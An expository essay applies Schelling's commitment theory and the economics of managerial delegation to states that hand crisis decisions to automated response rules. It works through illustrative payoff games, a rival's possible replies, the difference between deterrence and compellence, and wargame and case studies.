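# Strategic Delegation of Crisis Decisions to Automated Agents

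## Why a state might give up its choice in a crisis

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to an agent whose aims or instructions differ from one's own, in order to change how a rival behaves. In a military crisis, the principal, the party that hands over the decision, is usually a state's leadership. The delegate may be a general, a standing order or a machine. An automated response rule is a preset procedure by which a machine turns sensor readings or events into a military response without a new human decision. Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, is the best-known similar arrangement.

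A state might hand a crisis decision to a machine to change what its rival expects. A rival who thinks a leader will back down at the last moment has reason to push, but may decide against it after learning that nobody is left who could back down. Game theorists call this move commitment, which means giving up the ability to choose otherwise later so that others expect a particular action. The drawback is lost flexibility, since a leader who keeps the decision can do whatever the machine would have done, or something else if that turns out better.

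### The credibility problem

Much of this theory comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) defines a threat as a declaration that one will, in some contingency, do what one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. Schelling preferred the word "warning" for cases where one would want to do it anyway. The difficulty with a threat is that once the other side has defied it, carrying it out only adds to the damage.

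A two-move game illustrates why a state might give up its choice in a crisis. A challenger decides whether to seize disputed territory. If it holds back, the game ends and each side gets a payoff of 3. If it advances, the defender, which has threatened war, must either concede the territory or fight. Conceding gives the challenger 4 and the defender 1, while fighting gives each side −10. The payoffs are illustrative.

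Backward induction means solving such a game from its last move. If the challenger has advanced, the defender gets 1 by letting the territory go and −10 by fighting, so it lets the territory go. The challenger can work this out in advance. It therefore advances, which gives it 4 instead of 3. The defender ends with 1 because its threat of war doesn't deter the challenger.

The defender's threat to fight can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, even if the defender would not want to carry it out. In this equilibrium, the challenger holds back and the defender plans to fight if the challenger advances. The challenger would lose by advancing, and the defender gains nothing by changing a plan that is never tested. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the moment came,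 and this pair of strategies does not meet that requirement. The game theorist Reinhard Selten, who introduced the stricter test in the 1960s, credited Schelling with showing how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments, as Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*.

American governments in the Cold War worried daily about whether their threats to defend allies were credible. A state's threat to defend its homeland tends to be credible without any effort, but the state has to work to make a threat to defend someone else's territory credible. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France.

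In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a threat can be plausible even if it would hurt the threatener at least as much as the threatened party, contrary to a common intuition. If the defender's payoff from fighting in the example were −100, the challenger's payoffs would stay the same: 4 if the defender gives way, −10 if it fights, and 3 for holding back. The challenger's choice depends on whether it believes the defender will fight. A larger loss for the defender makes that harder to believe, but a defender that could bind itself to fight would deter just as well at −100 as at −10. Schelling allowed one exception. If either side may blunder, so that even a firm threat sometimes fails, the threatener has to consider how much it would lose by carrying the threat out.

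### The base crisis game

Many crises have no agreed order of moves. Two states confront each other over the same prize, and each must decide whether to yield or stand without knowing what the other has decided. Give the outcomes the same illustrative payoffs as before, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B yields | B stands |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A stands** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

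This is a game of Chicken. Each side most wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by one choice whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off when both make it. In Chicken, the best choice depends on what the rival will do. If the rival will yield, a state gets 4 by standing firm and 3 by yielding. If the rival will stand firm, the state gets 1 by yielding and −10 by standing firm. Commitment works because changing what a state expects its rival to do changes what the state itself wants to do.

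Two of the Nash equilibria are lopsided, with one state standing and the other yielding. Nothing in the payoffs picks out which state gets the better part. A third equilibrium treats the two alike. In it each state stands with some probability *p*, set so that the other gains nothing by favouring either choice:

- Yielding pays 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, which is 3 − 2*p*.
- Standing pays 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is 4 − 14*p*.

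Standing and yielding have equal expected payoffs when 12*p* = 1, so each state stands with probability 1/12 and expects 3 − 2/12, or about 2.83. Both stand, with disaster for both, once in 144 plays on average. The probability can also describe how unsure each leader is about the other, so neither has to choose at random. The two states cannot settle on yielding and get 3 each, because each would then do better by standing.

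Myerson analyzes a game with the same structure, in which two people each claim or defer over a valuable asset. He interprets the asymmetric equilibria as ownership. If everyone expects player 1 to claim and player 2 to defer, each does best by acting as expected. States in a crisis sometimes share an understanding of this kind. Schelling retells a story in which someone reminds the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that Berlin is not worth a war to him either. Khrushchev agrees, but points out that the West would have to be the one to cross a frontier. Where no such understanding exists, the symmetric equilibrium is a fair benchmark for what a state can expect without commitment.

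If A could bind itself to stand, and B knew it, B would have to choose between 1 for yielding and −10 for standing. B would yield, and A would get 4 instead of the benchmark 2.83. In the two-move deterrence game, a binding threat to fight would raise the defender's payoff from 1 to 3. A's commitment fixes its action, whereas the defender's fixes only how it will react, so the outcome still depends on what the challenger does. Most automated response rules are commitments to a reaction.

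### Schelling's answer: a weaker power to choose

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gave the first full statement of Schelling's idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows that he would go higher and waits. If the buyer is instead an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows this, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer therefore gains from having less authority.

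According to the same essay, an agent can produce this effect in two ways. The principal may give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other side see them. Or the agent may have incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the motorist it insures, because it has a reputation to protect when it handles later claims.

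*The Strategy of Conflict* gives a numerical example of the second way. A rival chooses left or right, and the principal then chooses top or bottom. The principal gets 5 from top-left, 1 from bottom-right and nothing otherwise, so it will answer left with top and right with bottom. The rival gets 3 from top-left and 5 from bottom-right, so it goes right, and the principal gets 1. Schelling then gives the principal's choice to a third party who gets 2 from top-left, 1 from top-right or bottom-left, and nothing from bottom-right. This agent does better with top whatever the rival has chosen. The rival would now get only 2 from going right, so it goes left and gets 3, and the principal gets 5. Even if the principal pays the agent's 2 itself, it keeps 3, three times what it could get by making the choice itself.

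Delegation is one form of what Schelling called relinquishing the initiative. He borrowed the "last clear chance" doctrine from accident law. Before a collision, there is often a period when one driver can still prevent it and the other no longer can. In bargaining terms, the driver who has lost control has won, provided the other driver notices. A state can also bind itself without losing control, by staking its reputation so that backing down would harm it, but the harm has to be large enough. With the illustrative payoffs, a defender gets 1 if it backs down and −10 if it doesn't, so it would still back down if the penalty for doing so were less than 11. Removing the option to back down avoids the need for a large enough penalty, which is much of the appeal of a machine.

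Schelling also saw that a commitment is weaker if someone can release the principal from it, because the other side can bargain with that person. If a buyer bets a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. In a military system, the equivalent is an override, which lets a human stop or reverse the delegate's action. A rival who knows that an override exists can keep hoping that someone will use it.

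Schelling was also more skeptical of automatic threats than his reputation suggests. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling grants that this display may have had some effect, but he doubts that the American government should rest its deterrent on anything like it, since a government that has to look responsible cannot keep appearing impetuous forever. He thought the hard part would be making the threat believable, because the Soviets would expect Washington to reconsider and find a way to give them another chance.

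### Four kinds of delegate

Writers on this subject often use "automation" or "delegation" for arrangements that commit a state in quite different ways.

A fixed rule links a stated event to a stated response, with or without a computer. A Norwegian directive of 1949, which Schelling cites, told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, to treat any order to stop as false, and to keep resisting under threat of bombing. He thought it was meant for discipline and morale, though an enemy who knew of it would have had to take it into account. The fixed rule is the standard case in theoretical work. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, treats an agent with irreversible instructions simply as a device that commits the player to a strategy. It also shows how a careless rule can fail: if two shops each advertise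 that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

A state can instead delegate to human officers through predelegation, which gives them advance authority to use weapons in stated circumstances. Its force as a commitment comes from who the officers are. Schelling saw 1960s proposals to give American theatre commanders nuclear authority as partly an attempt to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. An officer can recognise a false alarm but can also lose heart, which a rival may count on.

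A learning system's response comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. This matters for commitment because much of the theory assumes a delegate that outsiders can read. In one model that Kalai and colleagues discuss, each player delegates its choice to a computer program that reads the other side's program before deciding. A rival can tell what will happen by reading a short rule, but generally not by reading the millions of numerical settings inside a trained system. The principal may not be much better than the rival at predicting what the system would do in a crisis unlike its training data.

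A state that installs a system that only advises has not delegated its decision unless its leaders routinely follow the advice, which they might. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) gives several reasons why people defer to machines: they take the output for hard science, they assume the machine works at a speed and complexity beyond them, or they fear being outsmarted by it. Leaders with this habit have given up their choice without meaning to, and they have probably gained no bargaining power, because a rival who sees a human in charge will still expect that human to back down.

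### What has to hold for the move to work

Binding oneself to a ruinous response would not even be crazy, Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence*, if one could be sure that the other side understood the consequences and had control over itself. Spelled out, the argument needs three conditions:

1. The delegate will act.
2. The rival knows that it will.
3. The rival can still avoid the trigger.

The delegate must act just when the state would most like it not to. An override, a nervous officer or a broken sensor can prevent this, and so can leaders who secretly keep a way to stop it.

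Even a perfectly reliable delegate deters only adversaries who know about it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling called commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. The other side must also learn of the commitment before making its own. Schelling imagined two bargainers who send their final offers by letter, each binding once signed. If the letters cross in the post, both bargainers are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale.

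The strategy works only if the rival can still avoid the trigger, which is the condition enthusiasts most easily forget. Schelling illustrated this with a 1957 newspaper report of Japanese railway workers who stopped trains by sitting on the tracks. He suggested that the engineer's best reply would be to set the train rolling slowly, climb down in full view and let it go. The strikers could defeat that by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they told the engineer before he left the cab. Once he had left, telling him would be useless because nobody could stop the train.

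For the threat to work, the rival must also be safe if it complies. In one game in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a player gets 1 by defying a threat and 0 by complying, so the threat fails however firm it is. It works only when the threatener adds a binding promise of restraint, which raises the payoff for complying to 4. An automated response rule carries a similar promise that the machine will not respond if the rival holds back. A false trigger, in which the machine responds even though the rival has not done the forbidden thing, breaks that promise. Johnson lists spoofing and false-flag operations among the ways this could happen. He reported that, as of 2023, the nuclear-armed powers agreed that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighed any potential benefit of automating retaliatory launches.

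## What the economics of strategic delegation shows

In the mid-1980s economists applied Schelling's idea of a hired agent to the theory of the firm and worked out how much such an agent is worth. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, traces the idea from Schelling, who wrote of "conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation", to three papers about companies whose owners hire managers. John Vickers published the first in 1985. Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and Sklivas, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987), developed the idea further.

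All three papers use a two-stage game. Owners first set their managers' incentives publicly. The managers, who know both contracts, then compete in the market. Although owners care only about profit, they do best by hiring managers who also care about something else.

### Paying a manager to overproduce

Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price is *a* minus their total output. Each unit costs *c* to make. Write *A* for *a* − *c*. If the firms make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, each earns a margin of *A* − *q*₁ − *q*₂ on every unit, and firm 1's profit is (*A* − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁.

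Owner 1 rewards its manager for profit plus a bonus of *t*₁ per unit of output. This is Vickers's form of the contract, according to Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*; the two 1987 papers reward revenue instead and reach the same result. The manager therefore maximises (*A* + *t*₁ − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁, exactly as if the unit cost had fallen by *t*₁. Working back from the market stage:

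- Manager 1's best output, for any output by the rival, is (*A* + *t*₁ − *q*₂)/2. Manager 2's is the mirror image.
- Solving the two together gives *q*₁ = (*A* + 2*t*₁ − *t*₂)/3, and a margin of (*A* − *t*₁ − *t*₂)/3.
- Owner 1's profit is the product of those two expressions, (*A* − *t*₁ − *t*₂)(*A* + 2*t*₁ − *t*₂)/9.
- Owner 1 does best by setting *t*₁ = (*A* − *t*₂)/4. Owner 2 reasons the same way, so in equilibrium both set *t* = *A*/5.

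If an owner raises the manager's bonus by 3, that manager produces 2 more units and the rival's manager produces 1 fewer. The owner raises the bonus to get the rival to cut output. The rival does so because extra output earns less when the other firm is about to produce more. Such actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one side acts more aggressively, the other wants to act less aggressively.

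This example again uses an illustrative value, *A* = 60. If neither owner pays a bonus, each firm makes 20 units at a margin of 20 and earns 400. If only owner 1 pays one, the best bonus is 15. Firm 1 then makes 30 units, firm 2 makes 15 and the margin is 15, so the profits are 450 and 225. If both owners pay bonuses, each sets 12, and each firm makes 24 units at a margin of 12 and earns 288. In the table, "delegates" means the owner pays the output bonus, and firm 1's profit comes first.

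| | Firm 2 doesn't delegate | Firm 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 doesn't delegate** | 400, 400 | 225, 450 |
| **Firm 1 delegates** | 450, 225 | 288, 288 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An owner earns more by delegating, both when the rival doesn't (450 against 400) and when the rival does (288 against 225), but when both delegate, each earns 28% less than if neither did. One owner can't fix this by quitting alone, because if firm 2 keeps its bonus of 12 and firm 1 drops its own, firm 1's profit falls from 288 to 256.

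Owner 1 needs a manager because simply announcing that it will make 30 units would fail, for the same reason as the defender's bare threat of war. If the rival did cut back to 15 units, the owner would maximize its profit by making 22.5, earning about 506 instead of 450. A manager with a bonus of 15, however, wants to make 30 units when the rival makes 15. The firm ends up where it would be if it could fix its output first and leave the rival to adjust, which economists call Stackelberg leadership.

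Real firms write contracts like this. Ritz read the 2004 shareholder statements from General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, and found that all four tied executives' pay partly to market share. General Motors described its targets as "very aggressive". In June 2005 its discounts to buyers averaged $7,032 a vehicle, when several carmakers had little or no operating profit. The pattern fits the model, though Ritz admits that the evidence is selective, and a company might reward market share for reasons unrelated to its rivals' reactions.

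In Ritz's own model, which is useful for thinking about military delegates, paying managers for market share makes them more aggressive but also less likely to yield to a rival. Firms that pay this way face a milder prisoner's dilemma than firms that pay for output or revenue.

The dilemma also weakens when the firms are unequal, because the stronger firm can gain even when both delegate. *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021) studies owners who hire managers who overrate how special their product is, which again leads to more output. Suppose buyers would pay 10% more for the first unit of one firm's product because it is better, and the two products are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical). The paper's formulas then imply that mutual delegation raises the better firm's profit by about 5% and lowers the weaker firm's by about a third.

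Fanti and colleagues drop a different assumption, that owners dictate the bonus. If managers can bargain over it, then for some combinations of bargaining power and product similarity the owners do better to offer no bonus, and the dilemma disappears. A leadership whose armed forces help write their own standing orders may be in a similar position. It can't count on getting exactly the delegate it wants, which makes delegating less attractive.

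### Why price competition reverses the result

If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, the aggressive move is to cut one's price, and a rival that expects a cut wants to cut too. Actions like these, where more aggression by one side makes the other want to be more aggressive, are called strategic complements. In this case a tough manager hurts the firm, because the rival's manager responds by being tough too.

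This example is scaled up from one in Miller and Pazgal (2001), *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*. Each firm's unit sales equal 60 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production costs nothing. If neither owner delegates, each firm charges 40 and earns 1,600. If only owner 1 penalises its manager, by a little over 5 per unit sold, the manager charges about 43 and the rival raises its price to about 41. Firm 1 then earns 1,607 and firm 2 earns 1,658. If both owners impose a penalty, both firms charge nearly 44 and earn about 1,666 each.

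Each owner gains by making its manager less aggressive, whatever the other does, and when both do so, both end up better off than if neither had delegated. Waiting for the other to go first brings no advantage, even though an owner who goes alone gains less than its rival. The 1987 papers found that the incentives reverse between price and quantity competition. In Fershtman and Judd's version, owners who compete on price reward their managers for an extra unit by less than the profit it brings, whereas owners who compete on quantity reward them by more. Sklivas describes price-setting firms as moving towards collusion and quantity-setting firms towards perfect competition.

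Miller and Pazgal showed that the two kinds of competition lead to the same price and profits if owners can also tie a manager's pay to the rival's profit. In the scaled-up example, when firms set prices, each owner makes its manager care positively about the rival's profit, with a weight of one third. This raises the price from 40 to 45 and profits from 1,600 to about 1,688. When firms set quantities, each owner makes its manager want to hurt the rival, with a weight of minus one fifth, and the price falls from 48 to 45 and profits from 1,728 to about 1,688. The two cases differ only in how a manager responds to the other side's move, since the buyers, the products and the owners' control over their managers are the same.

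Chicken resembles the quantity game in that a state has more reason to yield when it is surer its rival will stand firm, so a tough delegate can help. But many crisis actions may work the other way. If mobilising troops or raising the alert level leads the rival to do the same, then under the same theory a state does better with a delegate more cautious than its leadership. A government that installs a tough automated response rule is counting on its rival to back off when pushed, and the economics can't establish whether it will.

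### Contracts that support cooperation

The contracts discussed so far make each manager tougher or softer across the board. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that delegation with richer contracts can support cooperation even between players who meet only once. They proved that when both contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off.

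A simple contract, again with *A* = 60, illustrates how this can happen. The two firms' joint profit is highest when each makes 15 units and earns 450. An owner can't secure this outcome just by ordering its manager to make 15, because the rival would make 22.5 and earn about 506, leaving the cooperative firm with about 338. Suppose instead that each owner pays its manager only for making 15 units plus 2 more for every unit by which the rival exceeds 15. A firm that makes *x* units more than 15 then has a margin of 30 − 3*x* and a profit of (15 + *x*)(30 − 3*x*), or 450 − 15*x* − 3*x*². Making more than 15 therefore reduces its profit, as does making less, so neither owner has a reason to change its contract.

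The same contract deters violations by making managers overreact to them, so managers would also overreact if they misread each other. Suppose they could adjust their output in turn, and one wrongly believed that the other had gone one unit over. The first would respond by going 2 units over, the other would then go 4 over, and the first would go 8 over.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions, including that the contracts are public and binding and that the players know one another's payoffs. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, report that the 1991 proof also assumes separable utility, meaning that the value an agent puts on money doesn't depend on anyone's actions. They drop that assumption and prove a broader result, of the kind economists call a folk theorem, for two principals with one agent each, whose pay may depend on what both agents do. They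 find that delegation can support any individually rational outcome, meaning any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure for itself.

A folk theorem predicts very little, because almost any outcome, wasteful or efficient, can be an equilibrium. Polo and Tedeschi attribute the single clear answer in the 1987 papers to tight limits on the contracts that owners may write. With a plain output bonus, an owner can make its manager produce more at every level of the rival's output, but can't change how strongly the manager reacts when the rival's output changes. If pay also depends on the rival's profit, the owner can choose both, and the dilemma is only one of many possible outcomes. This matters for automated response rules because they consist entirely of instructions about how to react.

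These contracts depend on what the rival's agent does, not on the rival's contract. According to Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, earlier work generally ruled out contracts that refer to each other. Katz removes this restriction and obtains a folk theorem that holds even when principals can't observe their agents' actions. Katz also gives an example in which contracts that refer to each other support outcomes that independent contracts cannot.

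*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes the 1991 result as a partial result for a special class of games, and extends the idea to any two-person game with finitely many choices. One of its examples is a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the two sides cooperate.

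In a crisis, the equivalent would be a rule to yield to a rival with the same rule and stand firm against any other. With the base game's illustrative payoffs, two states that both install this rule get 3 each. If only one installs it, a rival with a rule to stand firm regardless gets −10, and a rival with no rule can do no better than yield and get 1. The pair of rules is therefore an equilibrium in which both states yield, which they couldn't achieve by choosing for themselves. Kalai and colleagues caution that their devices are mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life. Each state's rule would have to identify the other's reliably, so each military would have to show its enemy its most sensitive instructions.

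### From firms to states

How much of this applies to a crisis depends on assumptions that are reasonable for a car company but often false for a government.

The model depends on enforceable contracts. A manager whose owner withholds a promised bonus can go to court, but no court will stop a government from cancelling its own standing order. Polo and Tedeschi explain that this is a serious problem because a rival has no reason to react to a public contract that the owner can secretly renegotiate with its manager. Play then often returns to what it would have been without delegation. But they also find that if side payments waste some money, and larger ones waste more, owners can write the original contract so that undoing it costs more than it gains. In the model of *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, contracts also keep their value if they are renegotiated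 before they become public, and owners can even use the renegotiation to coordinate on the highest joint profit.

Neither remedy helps a state much. A leadership that tells an officer to hold fire owes the officer no compensation, and it would give that order after the rival had moved. The assumption therefore fails for human delegates. A machine without an override could make the original order binding, as the court would, and this is probably the best argument the economics offers for automating a threat instead of predelegating it to an officer.

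The contracts must also be visible to the rival, because a hidden contract loses most of its effect. Fanti and colleagues note that by the end of 2005 more than 50 countries had adopted corporate governance codes of the kind that make firms disclose managers' contracts. Governments, however, classify their launch instructions.

Firms can adjust output by small amounts, so a small bonus has a small effect. A bonus of 1 raises a firm's own output by two thirds of a unit and cuts the rival's by one third. In the two-move deterrence game, the only choices are to fight or concede. With the game's illustrative payoffs, a general who values fighting 5 points more than the leadership does would still concede, and the challenger would still advance. Delegation deters the challenger only if the general's extra taste for fighting exceeds 11 points, the same threshold as for a penalty on backing down.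 A state therefore can't choose a moderate amount of toughness, as owners do when they choose a bonus of 12 instead of 15. The model of firms' output better suits the earlier, more gradual part of a crisis, when governments are deciding how many ships to send or how far to raise an alert.

The market game and the crisis game differ most in their losses. Suppose firm 2 never notices firm 1's bonus and goes on making 20 units, while firm 1's manager makes 30. The margin falls to 10 and owner 1 earns 300 instead of 400, but the firm survives and can rewrite the contract next year. If both owners delegate, each loses 112 out of 400. In the base crisis game, two states that have both bound themselves to stand get −10 each. A state facing a committed rival gets 1 if it has kept its freedom to yield, so delegating is no longer a dominant strategy. With these payoffs, the game is no longer the prisoner's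 dilemma of the 1987 papers, and the mild losses in that game are no reassurance about crises.

Finally, the players must know each other's payoffs. Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort their managers' incentives less when costs are uncertain, so uncertainty is a reason for restraint even in a market. In a crisis, the players know less about each other and mistakes do more harm. Suppose that some challengers want the territory enough to advance even if war is certain. In the two-move game, a defender that binds itself to fight gets 3 against an ordinary challenger and −10 against a determined one, while a defender that doesn't bind itself gets 1 against either. With these illustrative numbers, binding gives the defender a higher expected payoff only if the chance of meeting a determined challenger is below 2 in 13, or about 15%. If the defender's payoff from war were −100 instead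 of −10, the chance would have to be below 2%.

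## When only one side automates

In the base crisis game, state A gains by installing an automated response rule that visibly commits it to stand, because state B then does best to yield. With the illustrative payoffs, A gets 4 and B gets 1, compared with about 2.83 each when neither is committed. A gains at B's expense, as an owner does when only that owner pays an output bonus. But the two states avoid fighting, which they sometimes fail to do when neither is committed.

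This benchmark assumes that Schelling's three conditions hold perfectly: the rule never fails or misfires, B knows that nobody can cancel it, and B still has time to yield. It also assumes that both sides agree on which act sets off the response, and that B's forces obey when their leaders tell them to yield.

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, describes a naval version. A defender sets up a blockade of unmanned weapons, leaves them permanently in autonomous mode and programs them to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. An aggressor approaches with crewed ships. If the weapons behave predictably and the aggressor knows it, the blockade works as a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable case. If the weapons are unreliable but the aggressor believes they are reliable, the defender is bluffing, and the bluff lasts only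 until the aggressor begins to doubt it. If the weapons are reliable but the aggressor hasn't learned this, it has to guess how they will behave. If the defender has neither reliable weapons nor a clear signal, neither side knows what will happen when the ships come within the set distance.

### The rival's other replies

The base game gives B only two choices, but a state facing an automated rule has others, most of which are gambles. Suppose an action gives B a payoff of *G* if it works and −10 if it sets off A's response, which happens with probability *f*. B's expected payoff is then (1 − *f*)*G* − 10*f*, which is higher than the payoff of 1 from yielding when *f* is below (*G* − 1)/(*G* + 10). The thresholds below use the illustrative payoffs and are not estimates.

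B can act just below the trigger. If a small encroachment would raise B's payoff from 1 to 2, it is worth trying when the chance of setting off the rule is below 1 in 12 (about 8%). Three such steps would take B from 1 to 4 without setting off the rule. A precise trigger makes this easier because B knows how far it can go. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines American weapons in Korea that would strike North Korean targets once a critical mass of troops had crossed the border. A smaller force would presumably be safe. The United States could set the number lower, but Leys already worries that a large military exercise might set off the system.

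B can also act before A switches the rule on. If B binds itself first and A sees it, the positions reverse and B gets 4. Going to war to stop the installation is much harder to justify, because it gives B −10 now instead of 1, a loss of 11. If the war succeeded, B could expect 2.83 instead of 1 in each later crisis, so it would have to foresee more than six of them for the gains to exceed the loss.

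Fear can make a state more willing to attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. It sends a signal, and the rival then chooses between preventive war and waiting. The rival's choice depends heavily on how likely it thinks restraint is. A state installing an automated rule also has to convince its rival that it will show restraint if the rule could cover an attack. During a crisis the pressure is more immediate. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), published by the American research organisation RAND, Burgess Laird argues that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed would fear a sudden, crippling attack and feel pushed to strike first.

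B's third option is to try to disable the system or its sensors. If success leaves the choice to A's leaders, and they yield, B gets 4. If failure triggers the response, B needs a chance of success above 11 in 14, or about 79%, to justify trying. But if failure has no consequences, B loses little by trying. A therefore has a reason to make interference a trigger, though the system may then treat a fault as an attack. B also has to consider the sensors' other uses. Laird points out that many of Russia's early-warning radars and command networks serve both its conventional and its nuclear forces, so Moscow could interpret an attack on them as the start of a campaign against its nuclear arsenal.

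B can present A with a fait accompli by completing its action before the rule responds. The decision then falls back to A's leaders, who get 1 by accepting the loss and −10 by fighting over it. B gets 4 if this works, so it is better than yielding when the chance that the rule responds is below 3 in 14, or about 21%. Sacks notes that Chinese military strategy stresses this kind of rapid escalation, before an adversary can react. Automation counters this tactic better than it counters B's other replies, since a machine can respond faster than a cabinet can meet.

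B might instead automate too. If A's rule really is irrevocable, this is B's worst reply, because both sides then get −10. It makes sense only if B thinks there is at least a 79% chance that A can still withdraw its rule and will do so. Over several years the calculation changes, because B may want its own system in place before the next crisis. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* notes that American precision weapons in the 1991 Gulf War prompted China to start modernising its forces. Laird expected Russia to respond differently, by relying more on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, because it was short of money and had seldom matched American advances like for like. Matching has since occurred in the war in Ukraine. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how cheap drones at first helped Ukraine against a larger opponent, but the advantage eroded once both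 sides had them.

Finally, B can refuse to believe that the rule exists or that nobody can stop it. If A is in fact free to choose, it yields when B stands, so B should call the bluff only if it puts the chance that the rule is real below 3 in 14. If war meant −100 for B, that threshold would fall to about 3%, so even a doubtful claim can make B yield when war would be bad enough. B may also hope that a human will override the rule, but a 2003 case described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) should make it cautious. During the American-led invasion of Iraq, an American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. The system's operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted it.

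These gambles can be much worse for A than for B. Suppose B attempts a fait accompli with a 15% chance of setting off the rule. B's expected payoff is 1.9, which is better than yielding. A loses the prize if B succeeds and gets a war if B fails, so its expected payoff is −0.65, which is worse than it would have been without the rule.

### Why it is easier to deter than to compel

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action, while compellence, Schelling's term, uses one to bring an action about or undo one. Automation suits deterrence better, partly because the rival has less reason to gamble. In the two-move deterrence game, a challenger that holds back gets a payoff of 3, so it defies the rule only if the chance of a response is below 1 in 14. A state that complies with a compellent rule has to give something up and gets only 1, so it defies the rule if that chance is below 3 in 14. With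 these illustrative payoffs, a compellent rule has to be three times as believable as a deterrent one.

Deterrent and compellent threats also differ in what happens if the rival does nothing. Under a deterrent rule, the rival complies by staying where it is, which requires no orders and can continue indefinitely, so the rule stays idle. A compellent rule needs a deadline, and the machine responds if the rival hasn't acted by then. A slow cabinet, a broken communications link or a commander who argues about his orders could therefore start a war that both governments were trying to avoid. A bears some of this risk. With the illustrative payoffs, its expected gain over the benchmark disappears once there is more than a 1 in 12 chance that B tries to comply and fails.

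The machine also has to recognise compliance. Sensors can register a ship crossing a line fairly easily, but a withdrawal is harder to define. Somebody has to settle in advance how many troops must leave, how far they must go and whether a disabled vehicle left behind counts as a violation. A human negotiator can accept a withdrawal that is 90% complete and give the other side until morning to finish, but a preset rule can do this only if somebody wrote that exception into it.

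Leys uses a hypothetical war between the United States and China to illustrate Schelling's point that coercion needs credible assurances as well as credible threats. Each side has destroyed much of the other's communications in the Pacific. Before losing contact, the United States sent out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval vessel they met. Two weeks later, the United Nations arranges a ceasefire. A submersible that has received no word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser, the Americans have to admit that they can't call the others off, and China breaks off the talks. A state can make a credible threat with a weapon it can't stop, but it can't offer to hold that weapon back in exchange for a concession.

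A state can avoid some of these difficulties by taking what it wants first and automating the threat afterwards. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, imagines Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening nuclear use if NATO intervenes. Automating that threat might make it more believable. It would look like deterrence, because Moscow would be asking NATO only to stay out, but its purpose would be to make the alliance abandon a commitment. Sacks observes that Chinese writers tend to merge deterring an opponent with compelling one, and to treat deterrence as a step towards larger political goals, whereas American commanders treat it as an end in itself. Beijing and Washington might therefore disagree about whether a particular automated threat defends the status quo or changes it.

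### RAND's wargame

Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues (2020), in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, report a wargame about autonomous weapons in a conventional conflict. In the scenario, China dominates its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it. Every side had autonomous systems, so the game was not a pure test of one-sided automation, but the sides delegated very different decisions to their machines. Yuna Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question behind the game was whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

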